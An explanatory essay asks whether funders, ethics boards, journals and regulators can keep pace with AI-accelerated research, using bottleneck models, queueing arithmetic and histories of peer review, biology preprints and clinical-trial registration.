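# Can Scientific and Public Institutions Keep Pace with Research Accelerated by AI?

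## What would it mean for institutions to keep pace with science?

In the study of science, institutions are the bodies and settled practices that govern research. Examples include funding agencies, ethics boards, journals, drug regulators and the standard of proof that mathematicians share. Each handles research at its own speed, and most settled into that speed when people did all the work. As of December 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) does part of that work, and in a few fields it finishes its part within days.

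### From an idea to a treatment

Medicine has the longest path from discovery to use. FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI laboratory, built Robin, which picked out a candidate drug for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease of older people that often leads to blindness. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, credits Robin with doing in hours the reading and data analysis that would take a research team weeks or months. Suppose a university team now wants to bring such a candidate to patients.

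The team first needs money. A funder such as the US National Institutes of Health sends the application to other researchers in the field for peer review. Blekhman says the wait from submission to award is 12 to 18 months, and that most proposals go through years of revision and resubmission.

Then the team needs permission, which takes many months. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve work on human subjects, and a separate committee must approve work on animals. Work with dangerous pathogens or protected genetic data needs further approvals. If another university holds the tissue samples, lawyers on both sides must agree on a contract before anyone ships them.

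The speed of experiments depends largely on biology. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases the animals must grow old before researchers can take a first useful measurement. Shared instruments also have waiting lists. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay noticed that such limits affected even Robin's test. The system had proposed using cells taken fresh from the eye, but the laboratory used a standard cell line that it could get sooner.

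When the team has a result, it can post a preprint, a version made public before peer review, and send the paper to a journal. The editor may now need months to find willing reviewers, and revisions can take years. If the finding holds up, clinical trials follow, which require new ethics approvals and years of recruiting participants. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether a company may sell the drug. After that, insurers or health services decide whether to pay for it, and doctors decide whether to prescribe it. Only then can the drug improve patients' eyesight. Realised gains are benefits that reach the public or other researchers, as opposed to results that have only been produced.

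### Three ways of being slow

Complaints about slow institutions run together three things that need different cures.

Processing time is how long an institution takes to handle one case, such as a paper, a grant application or a drug. A passport office that returns each passport after three weeks has a processing time of three weeks.

Capacity is how many cases an institution can handle in a given period. If a driving-test centre has four examiners and each can test seven learners a day, its capacity is 28 tests a day, however short each test is.

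Rule-change time is how long the institution takes to change its rules after a new technology or problem appears. A city council may need three years to decide whether electric scooters can use the cycle lanes, even while its clerks issue parking permits the same afternoon people apply. Institutional lag means delay from any of these sources.

As the council's clerks show, an institution can do well on one of processing time, capacity and rule changes but badly on another, because each depends on something different. Processing time depends on the steps each case must go through in sequence. Capacity depends on how many cases the staff can handle at once, so a journal that takes a year over every paper can still publish thousands a year if it has enough reviewers. Recruiting more reviewers raises the number of papers without making any one reviewer read faster. Rule changes depend on agreement,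 often among people with a stake in the old rule, and extra staff do little to produce that.

Processing time and capacity do affect each other once a queue forms. Suppose an ethics board can decide 100 applications a month and needs two weeks for each. With 90 arriving a month, applicants wait about two weeks. If 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every month and reaches 240 after a year. The next applicant then waits almost two and a half months before anybody opens the file, even though the board works as fast as before. AI can cause such a backlog just by making applications, papers and candidate drugs easier to produce. The reader who noticed the switch of cells concluded that if software proposes candidates faster than laboratories can test them, laboratories will test a shrinking share, and the software's ranking will increasingly determine which ones get tested.

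### What AI had changed by December 2026

Scientists' use of AI has grown near-exponentially for well over a decade in almost every field, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). But the change has been abrupt in mathematics, where ideas can be put to use quickly because a theorem doesn't need testing on animals or patients, or a regulator's approval.

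The Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century, describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict weather. In 1934 the mathematician Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but he left open whether those solutions always stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. On September 8, 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a proof that they do not. It shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that can use tools and send each other messages, found the proof in about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The model was not available to the public, according to Quanta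 Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Checking was quick as well. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a second model needed another 17 hours to produce and verify a proof in Lean, a computer program that can confirm every step. Scientific American wrote that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct. The whole process, from launch to verified proof, took less than four and a half days. When Live Science reported on it that month, the proof had not yet been formally peer reviewed and the Clay Institute had given no verdict, but mathematicians were already arguing over who deserved credit.

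An acceleration factor is the old duration of a task divided by the new one, and dividing the problem's ninety years by four days would give a misleading one. No team had worked on the problem continuously since 1934, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which included much of what earlier mathematicians had learned. OpenAI had also set agents on all the open Millennium problems before moving them to the one that looked most promising, so 88 hours is the time for a success selected partly because it was going well. The effort was also expensive, and company representatives told reporters that a customer would have paid about $15 million for something similar. Still, a central problem of mathematics went from open to settled in a working week.

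Where research needs cells, animals or patients, the change has been slower, and the speed-ups come from other sources. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six parts is AI drug design. The company got its speed by building its own animal facility, keeping veterinarians on standby and obtaining approval for its protocols in advance. Advance approval meant that nobody had to wait for a committee, even though the committee decided no faster. Going from design to data in a day is impressive, but a drug at that stage is still far from reaching patients. That gap is relevant to forecasts such as the one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10.

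### Cultural lag and the dilemma of control

The worry that society adjusts too slowly to its inventions is much older than AI. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag". He argued that tools and machines tend to change first and the laws and customs surrounding them change later, with a period of "maladjustment" in between.

His main case was industrial accidents in the United States. By his estimate, railways and factories were injuring enough workers by 1850–70 to justify automatic compensation. Instead, an injured worker had to sue for negligence, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that a fellow worker had been careless. These claims were also slow, and a commission in Ohio found an average delay of more than a year. State compensation laws became widespread only around 1915, about half a century late. Once states began to act, they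 passed laws quickly. Five had compensation laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had passed them ten years later. Germany and Austria, which used much the same machines, had acted in the 1880s, while American courts had struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. The length of the American delay seems to have had more to do with courts and politics than with difficulty understanding the technology.

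The weak point in Ogburn's account is the date when the lag begins. He had no accident statistics for the early years, so he worked from the growth of railways, coal, iron and industrial employment, and then judged when the law should have changed. Someone who thought the old negligence law was fair would find no lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's history, reports that critics attacked it for this subjectivity but many intellectuals still used it. Technology also need not change first. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* cites Ogburn's own example of India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion drove change in the rest of the culture.

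In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described a dilemma that makes keeping pace harder. Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Faster institutions would solve only half of this problem, because even a regulator that could rewrite its rules in a week would, in the early years, still be guessing at what to write.

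To cope with the dilemma, Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct, such as many small plants rather than a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Scholars also disagree about how sound the dilemma is. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions its assumptions about timing, knowledge and the power to act, while *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the tension between knowledge and control as deeper than Collingridge did.

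### The pacing problem, and an objection

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the concern that law cannot keep up with science and technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the standard statements of it. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, of Arizona State University's law school, divides the problem into two parts: many laws are written as if the world will not change, and the bodies that could update them are getting slower.

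For the first, Marchant gives an example from 1990, when the US Congress tied graduated penalties for smog to a specific ozone limit, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and revision followed. For the second, he points to legislatures that act only when a crisis briefly makes action possible, and to agencies that must produce ever more analysis before they can issue a rule.

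Two of his other cases show different kinds of slowness. The Delaney Clause, a US law of 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that at least half of all chemicals may cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996, a rule-change time of 38 years. In the Microsoft antitrust case, an appeals court complained in 2001 that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, "an eternity in the computer industry". That delay was processing time, which a new statute would not by itself have shortened.

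Marchant has stronger evidence about technology than about law. He tracks technological change with long-run data, such as the growth of one public database from 606 DNA sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. His evidence about law consists of cases, which he himself calls "at least anecdotal", and he grants that scholars dispute how much rulemaking has slowed.

Four years earlier, the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) argued in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* that talk of law losing a race with technology overstates the trouble. Old laws usually apply to new things without confusion. Traffic rules did not need rewriting when cars got electric windows. A Massachusetts court readily treated a name typed at the end of an email as a signature, since earlier courts had accepted a name at the end of a telegram.

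She accepts that the law may need to change in four situations, and the railways produced all of them. Trains brought new dangers that called for new safety rules. It was unclear whether a contract to run tracks over someone's land created a property right. Carriers' duty to deliver goods to the customer's door covered railways, where it made no sense. An old doctrine treated a right to cross land as personal unless its holder owned property nearby, and the reason for this no longer held when the holder was a railway company.

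Bennett Moses's list also works as a test for research institutions. A journal's requirement that reviewers declare conflicts of interest applies in the same way whatever software helped write the paper, but a rule about who counts as an author may need clarifying. Anyone claiming a lag in rule-change time has to identify a particular rule that fails in one of her four ways, because new technology alone does not prove that a rule has failed.

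### Whether institutions lag, and whether it matters

We can measure how far institutions lag by how long cases wait, how fast the backlog grows, and how many years pass between a real defect in a rule and its repair. Whether the lag reduces realised gains is a separate, harder question, because answering it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a faster institution.

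The answers can differ. Other mathematicians could read the Navier–Stokes proof, which had been checked by machine, on the day OpenAI released it, so the lack of journal review did little to delay its use. But a patient with macular degeneration normally can't get a new drug until the regulator has decided. Each month of processing means a month of lost sight for someone if the drug works, but protects people if it is harmful.

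Some lags cause no delay because a slower step is happening at the same time. A contract that takes six months to negotiate delays no one if the mice for the experiment need nine months to breed. Other lags do harm without creating a visible queue. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, and Blekhman attributes them to firms having reorganised their work around what computers did well. Until they reorganised, firms had computers but missed most of the benefit.

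There is also a case for accepting some lag on purpose. In his introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland considers letting ethics boards and funders oversee early research, with the regulator stepping in only when a product nears the public. This would spare regulators from studying thousands of ideas that never leave the laboratory. But he objects that by the time the regulator steps in, other systems may have been built around the design, and changing it may be nearly impossible.

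## How much can one slow step hold back the whole?

When the steps of a project follow one another, its length is the sum of their lengths. Speeding up one step helps less and less as that step shrinks, because the others take as long as before. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put this into a formula for medical research:

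total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + incompressible time

Compressible time is time that AI or robots could shorten. Incompressible time, such as the weeks a tumour takes to grow in a mouse, stays the same no matter how good the machines become.

### A three-year project

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the formula to an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate. Cognitive work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, takes 24 months. Laboratory work takes the other 12, including three when the researchers can only wait for cells or animals to grow.

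If AI does the cognitive work 100 times faster and robots do the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster, the 24 months shrink to about a week and the nine months to about 11 days. The three months of growing don't change. The project now takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the old time, and biological waiting rises from a twelfth of the project to five-sixths.

The factors of 100 and 25 come from 20 speed-ups that the team found in 16 publications, in a search that ended in March 2025. Most were either small or very large. One robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 by hand, while an AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes that human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours to write. The team considered a factor of two realistic for the AI of the time, which cuts the project to 19.5 months, and used 100 and 25 for a future system. The large factors mostly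 describe single tasks under good conditions, and the team warns against assuming that they shorten a whole project by as much.

Hebenstreit and colleagues make a larger assumption when they count every step outside the laboratory, including ethics approval and publication, toward the 24 cognitive months. At 100 times the speed, an ethics board that needed three months would decide in a day, and a journal that needed half a year would finish in two days. That would take a change in the institutions as well as better AI.

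They did not calculate what happens if the institutions stay as they are, but this can be calculated from the delays they cite. They put ethics approval at 50 to 138 days, and the midpoint is 94 days, or about 3.1 months. They cite an average of 199 days, or about 6.5 months, from preprint to journal publication. The last column of the table is a new calculation that takes both waits out of the 24 cognitive months and holds them fixed.

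| Part of the project (months) | Without AI | Everything cognitive 100x faster | Approval and publication unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, planning, analysis, writing | 14.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ethics approval | 3.1 | under 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Preprint to publication | 6.5 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Laboratory work | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for biology | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 36.0 | 3.6 | 13.1 |

With the two waits fixed, the project takes 13.1 months, so the gain falls from 10x to about 2.7x. Even if better AI cut the time for thinking and laboratory work to zero, the project would still take 12.6 months, a gain of 2.9x. Halving the two waits would help far more, cutting the project to 8.3 months and raising the gain to 4.3x.

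The result depends on the assumed delays. Ethics approval in 50 days would raise the gain to 3.1x, and approval in 138 days would lower it to 2.5x. A wait of a given length reduces the gain less in a longer project. If everything except the two waits took twice as long, the gain would be about 3.8x.

The speedup also depends on whether we measure to the preprint or to journal publication. Other researchers can use a result once the preprint is out, so their wait falls from 29.5 months to 6.6, a speedup of about 4.5x. The remaining 6.5 months until journal publication still matter to a young scientist who needs the publication to get a job, and to a doctor who won't change a treatment based on an unreviewed paper.

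### Where the waiting time goes

The ethics figures come from *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020), which followed the same plan for an observational study of brain injuries through ethics review at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The median approval time was 50 days where a local committee decided, 138 days where the plan first went to a central committee, and 114 days across all hospitals. Approval took one day in Serbia and Romania and 535 days at one British centre. No committee rejected the study.

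Some of that time went to duplicate reviews. In Belgium, Germany, Hungary and Italy, most hospitals had their own committee review the entire plan again after a central committee had approved it, and the median was 189 days, compared with 98 days in the five countries where one approval covered every hospital. The two groups of countries differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a health ministry could save months by removing the second review, without any help from AI.

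Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a review time of 17 weeks for journals. The figure comes from *Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017), which used experiences that authors reported on a website between 2013 and 2016. It is the average time accepted papers spent with the journal, usually over two rounds of review, excluding the time authors spent revising. The average was 12 weeks in medicine and 25 in economics and business. Authors chose whether to report, so the sample isn't representative.

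Very little of those 17 weeks is spent working. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that a reviewer spends about six hours on a report, a cautious value from surveys with answers between five and eight and a half hours. Reviewers of the same paper work in parallel, so two successive rounds take about 12 hours of reading. If software did all that reading instantly and nothing else changed, authors would hear back about one and a half working days sooner.

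A submitted paper spends much of its time waiting for someone to get to it. Reviewers and many editors work unpaid, between other duties. Huisman and Smits found that editors took 12 days on average to reject a paper without sending it out for review, and more than four weeks in 17% of cases, although a look at the abstract is often enough. Paying reviewers seems to help somewhat. In one study that Huisman and Smits cite, the median time to a first response fell from 90 days to 70 when the journal paid them.

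Newer figures show longer waits, though they cover only 18 manuscripts. They come from *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, a report on a small trial of a new review model. Fourteen of the manuscripts had appeared in journals, on average 13 months after submission. The other four were still unpublished after an average of 22 months. If publication took 13 months instead of 6.5, the gain in the three-year project would be only 1.8x.

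### What eight researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight biomedical researchers to judge their estimates. Each had led or coordinated a project published in a prominent journal such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. These projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one, and the researchers named publication among the slowest steps.

The respondents were split on whether the institutional steps could speed up. Four of the seven who answered thought it plausible that ethics approval could become a hundred times faster, and three of eight thought the same of publication. Another wrote that the speed of peer review and of co-authors' replies "cannot be changed". It is therefore pessimistic to assume the fixed waits in the table and optimistic to assume that a journal decides in two days.

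The eight researchers also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. Two called the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools a moderate limit, four called it major and two called it crucial. The time assimilation takes adds to the waits in the table, since a published result can go unused for years.

Agreement among eight people is weak evidence. If 70% of all such researchers held this view, a random sample of eight would be unanimous about one time in 17. These eight were successful authors who had agreed to take part, not a random sample. Nearly all of them thought a hundredfold acceleration was too high for forming hypotheses and designing experiments, but they answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and some might now answer differently.

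### When tasks depend on one another

In computer design, the arithmetic of the three-year project is called Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If work that takes up a share p of a program's running time becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Even if work that takes half the running time became instantaneous, the program would run only twice as fast.

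Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, built a more general model that includes money. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he asks how much progress a laboratory gets for each dollar if machines do some tasks and people do the rest. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase he borrows from Dario Amodei. The answer depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and a number called theta, which describes how badly weak performance on one task holds back the others.

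Theta determines how the tasks combine. If r is the output of each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^theta)^(1/theta)

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one to a million. At theta = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and the result is about 500,000. As theta approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, and the result approaches 1,000. At theta = −1, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, it is the harmonic mean, and the result is just under 2. As theta falls far below zero, the result approaches 1, the output of the worse task.

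Jones uses that value for his main examples. He assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and materials and two-thirds on people, roughly as in official statistics. Even if the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of only 2.25.

The 2.25x speedup is more than the 1.5x that Amdahl's law gives for removing a third of the work. Infinitely productive machines cost almost nothing to use, so the laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on people. This speeds up the human tasks by another 1.5x, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25.

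Even that estimate is too high, because much of the spending in that third goes on buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators, which AI cannot replace. If AI takes over only half of the tasks in this group, the limit is 1.44x.

Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. At theta = −1, with infinitely good machines, the limit is

1 ÷ (⅔ × share of human tasks that people still do)²

Automating a quarter of the tasks people now do raises the limit on acceleration to 4x, and automating 90% raises it to 225x. A tenfold acceleration is impossible until machines do about half of those tasks, however capable the machines are. To reach it with 60% automated, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, while with 80% automated, about ten times would be enough.

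In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) compares research to walking down a long corridor of closed doors. An AI system that proposes new materials labels many of the doors, but choosing a door is often only the beginning of the work. He mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is radically faster than the old laboratory methods, but most of the work of making a drug comes after the prediction.

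The limits look more exact than the evidence for theta justifies. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) compared the citations received by the work of teams of scientists and inventors with the citations each team's members usually got. The weaker members' usual citations predicted the team's success better than the stronger members' did, and the best prediction was typically close to the harmonic mean of all the members' figures. Theta was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied, with a median of about −1.

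But this measures how colleagues of different standing combine, and Jones applies it to how tasks combine when a machine does some of them. One example he gives in support is that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The example supports a value of theta below zero, but it can't show whether theta is −½ or −2, and the limits depend heavily on which. With 90% of human tasks automated, Jones's formula gives a limit of 3,375x at theta = −½ and 58x at theta = −2. With a quarter automated, the limits are 8x and 2.8x.

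Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. They argue that intelligence can at most make physical production fully efficient, so its value levels off unless physical capacity grows too. Their conclusion depends on intelligence and physical capacity being hard to substitute for each other. Hebenstreit and colleagues allow a related exception, in which a good enough computer simulation could replace some animal experiments and remove the wait for their biological processes.

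Small gains are still worth having. Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, roughly 1.44 times the original rate, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

Treating institutions as tasks extends Jones's model, although he goes part of the way in a footnote. He lists the steps of an economics project that uses US census data, including getting the Census Bureau's approval at the start and clearing the results for release at the end. But his model assumes that a laboratory can speed up any remaining human task by spending more on it. In practice, a laboratory can hire another technician, but it usually can't pay an ethics board to decide sooner. The plain version of Amdahl's law is a better guide for such fixed waits. If they made up the entire human two-thirds of the work, infinitely good machines would make the whole process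 only 1.5 times as fast.

Jones's model also measures progress per dollar, while the example of the three-year project measures delay, and waiting affects the two differently. Each result comes later, but a team may produce as many a year as before, because it can work on something else while it waits for an ethics board. The delays add up when each project needs the result of the one before. Ten such projects in a row would take 30 years without AI, three years if everything cognitive sped up, and about 11 years with approval and publication unchanged.

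### When cases arrive faster than people can handle them

If teams start more projects while they wait, they send more applications and papers to the same boards and journals. The capacity of these boards and journals then becomes the limit, and the delay can grow much faster than the number of submissions.

In the simplest model of a queue, one clerk handles cases one at a time. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. The load is the rate of arrivals divided by the clerk's capacity. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

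time the clerk needs for an average case ÷ (1 − load)

If an average case takes a day, applicants wait two days at 50% load, five days at 80%, 20 days at 95% and 100 days at 99%. Going from 80% to 95% takes less than a fifth more applications but quadruples the wait. This happens because the clerk can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one, and a fuller schedule leaves fewer hours for catching up. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog grows without limit.

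Because a journal has many reviewers working at once, waits stay short until the load is closer to 100%, and then they also rise steeply. People also react as a backlog grows. Authors withdraw papers, editors reject more of them unread, and tired reviewers skim. A journal can therefore be badly short of capacity while its average review time looks normal.

Peer review was already a large job before AI added to it. Aczel and colleagues estimate that reviewers spent about 130 million hours on 21.8 million reports in 2020. They also estimate that for every 100 papers submitted, editors reject 45 without review and reviewers write about 140 reports on the other 55. These figures depend on several guesses about acceptance rates, and they think the true total is higher. *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* (2025) cites several studies in which editors had to send more invitations than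 ever to find reviewers, which slowed publication.

The average reviewer writes 4.73 reports a year, which takes about 28 hours at six hours each. If AI multiplied the number of papers by ten and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each would have to spend about 284 hours a year on reviews, or seven full working weeks. Few universities would want to give their staff that much time for unpaid reviewing.

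Because the curve is steep, small reductions in work can also shorten a queue a great deal. Aczel and colleagues assume that the average published paper went to two journals before one accepted it. If the second journal reused the first one's reports and needed one fewer of its own, reviewers would write about 22% fewer reports. In the simple queue, that would cut the load from 95% to about 75% and the average time from 20 days to about four.

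Faster reading can work the same way. It directly saves authors only a day and a half, but a reviewer who needs less time for each paper can agree to review more, and then fewer papers wait for a reviewer. Whether that happens depends on what reviewers do with the hours they save.

### When the rules are out of date

Slow rule changes need not delay any single project, because researchers can carry on under the old rule. But the old rule fits their work less and less well. If science runs ten times faster, as much progress happens during a three-year delay in changing a rule as would have happened in thirty years at the old rate.

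If a rule fits its field for ten years and an institution then takes three years to replace it, the rule in force is out of date for three years in every 13. If the field moves ten times as fast, it outgrows the rule after one year but the replacement still takes three, so the rule in force is out of date for three years in every four. Both figures assume that the drafters keep revising until the new rule takes effect. If they settle the content at the start of the three years, the faster field will have outgrown the new rule before it comes into force.

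Science as a whole could speed up tenfold only if most of the other slow steps became faster first. At the 2.7x speedup of the three-year project, the same three-year delay spans as much progress as used to take about eight years.

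## How quickly do journals and preprint servers change?

In 2005, medical journals established a new practice within a year of announcing it. Biologists took about half a century to adopt preprints after the US government first paid to circulate them. Taking three years to change a rule would be slow compared with the journals but very fast compared with the biologists.

| Practice | Need or tool appeared | Practice became normal | Gap |
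|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review at journals | After 1945, as papers multiplied and grew more specialised | 1970s | About 30 years |
| Preprints in biology | 1961, with the first large scheme | From 2013 | About 50 years |
| Registration of clinical trials | Calls by the mid-1980s, a public US registry in 2000 | 2005 | About 20 years from the calls, five from the registry, one from the journals' announcement |

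These gaps depend on the starting dates, which are as debatable as the ones Ogburn chose for cultural lag. For example, the years before a journal needed referees shouldn't count as a delay in appointing them.

### Peer review

Peer review is younger than the scientific journal, though people often assume the two are equally old. *Biomedical publishing*, a history of medical journals, dates the first outside referees to the eighteenth century and says scientific societies generally used them to protect their own reputation rather than to judge a paper's merits. The historian Melinda Baldwin, in *In Referees We Trust?*, traces the first refereeing systems to the societies' journals in the early nineteenth century.

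Other journals followed at very different times. The *British Medical Journal* began to review submissions systematically in 1893, according to *Emerging trends in peer review*. *Nature* had no systematic outside refereeing until 1973, as Baldwin explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018). *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* also had no routine refereeing until after the 1950s, and *The Lancet* introduced it in 1976.

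The change has two compatible explanations, one practical and one political. After the Second World War, journals received many more papers, on subjects too specialised for an editor to judge alone, and the photocopier made it easy to send a paper to several referees. The political explanation begins in the 1970s, when critics attacked public spending on science in the United States and scientists wanted to answer to the public without losing control of funding decisions. Baldwin argues that scientists therefore presented expert refereeing as the process that made science credible, and that this spread the belief that only refereed work was legitimate.

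The timing favours the political explanation for the journals that waited longest. When *Nature* changed its practice, the number of papers had been growing for more than 20 years and photocopiers were already common. Baldwin also finds that journals did not have a worse reputation for lacking referees. Bennett Moses's test requires somebody to point to a rule that fails, and by that test *Nature* had little to fix before the 1970s. Editors probably saw no good reason to change for much of the 30-year gap.

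### Preprints in biology

Biologists had a reason to want preprints in the 1960s, because journals were slow. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes how the National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to help. In 1961, Errett Albritton, an NIH administrator, and two biochemists devised the Information Exchange Groups. A member sent a draft or comment to the NIH, which paid to copy it and mail it to everyone else in the group.

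The first group, on how cells extract energy from food, began with 32 members and had 386 four years later. By the end of 1965 the scheme had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had sent out 2,561 different documents. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, refused to join at first because he thought there was already "far too much careless and rapid communication". Four years later he was proposing colleagues for a new group, and he later circulated one of his best-known ideas through it. In surveys, 94% of members who answered said that a document from the scheme had improved a decision about their research.

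The journals ended the scheme within a year. In April 1966 the American Association of Immunologists voted 56 to 39 against publishing articles in its journal that the immunology group had circulated. That September, editors from 13 leading biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed to refuse any article that had gone through any of the groups, most without asking their societies or editorial boards. Since no biologist could do without journal publication, the NIH announced in November that it would close the scheme the following March.

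The editors said they were protecting the quality of science. David Green, a co-founder of the scheme, thought they feared their journals would lose prestige, because members were reading papers six months to a year before the journals printed them. Cobb largely agrees with Green, but the scheme's cost also counted against it. The NIH expected to spend $400,000 on it in 1967 (more than $3 million in 2017 prices), and the cost rose with each new member.

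Physicists met the same hostility. The editor of *The Physical Review* called a proposed exchange for physics preprints "a great disservice". But the libraries of large physics laboratories had collected preprints for years, and they kept doing so. From 1969 the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center ran a preprint service for particle physics, which had about 1,600 subscribers within a year. In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg replaced paper with an automated email server, which became arXiv. It spread gradually from one field to others, and publishers could see that it did not harm their journals.

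Biologists tried again in 1999, when Harold Varmus, then head of the NIH, proposed a similar server called e-Biomed. The scientists who replied to his consultation overwhelmingly supported it. But journal publishers lobbied against it, and a federation of biological societies threatened to use its influence in Congress over the NIH's budget. Varmus dropped the proposal within four months.

The third attempt succeeded. Two servers, bioRxiv and PeerJ Preprints, opened in 2013 and met little resistance. Cobb suggests several reasons but warns that nobody has studied them systematically. Young researchers on short contracts could no longer wait for journals. The new servers offered only to circulate papers and left certification to the journals. Publishers also had less to fear because universities and funders still judged scientists by the journals they published in.

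By then most of the journals' rules had already changed. *The Case for Open Preprints in Biology* noted around that time that almost all the major publishers in biology accepted papers already posted as preprints, yet biology had "effectively no preprint culture". Some biologists feared that rivals would steal their ideas. Others thought a preprint broke the rule against publishing the same work twice. So part of the 50 years was the time biologists took to start posting preprints after most journals allowed them.

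### Registration of clinical trials

A trial registry is a public list in which researchers describe a trial before they enrol patients. Without one, a company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or report a different outcome from the one it set out to measure, and nobody outside will know, so doctors see mostly the good results.

Experts had long complained about this. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report trials, reports almost 40 years of growing calls for action, and *The ICMJE and URM* describes an even older argument about publishing every trial. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Sponsors had to register some kinds of trial there, but many did not. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that when the FDA checked May to July 2004, the NIH had registered 95% of the required trials it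 funded, while drug companies had registered only 66% of theirs.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading medical journals, announced that its members would stop considering unregistered trials for publication. From July 1, 2005, researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling the first patient. They had until September 13 to register trials already under way.

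Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that the industry and researchers resisted at first because they feared that registration would be a burden and would stifle competition. They later complied. The number of trials in the registry rose by 73% between May and October 2005, and universities rushed the most to register before the deadline, according to Ganguli, in *A Question of Quality*. Deborah Zarin, who worked at the registry, gave some of the credit to public anger over Vioxx and Paxil, two drugs whose makers were accused of playing down evidence of harm. But in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* she said that the "avalanche" came only after the editors' announcement.

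The change was so quick because authors wanted to publish in a few leading journals. A trial that none of them would print did little for a professor's career or a company's marketing. One journal acting alone might have lost good trials to its rivals, but these journals acted together. The rule was also easy to enforce, since an editor only had to check the registration date against the date the first patient enrolled. Authors did the extra work, using a registry that others had already built.

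It was harder to get authors to register well. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) examined 2,670 trials that companies registered in those months. In 24% of the records, about 640 trials, the field for the primary outcome was blank. The primary outcome is the main result a trial is designed to measure, and a company that leaves it blank can still choose the most flattering one afterwards. An editor could see at once whether a trial had a registration number, but had to read the entry to judge whether it was useful.

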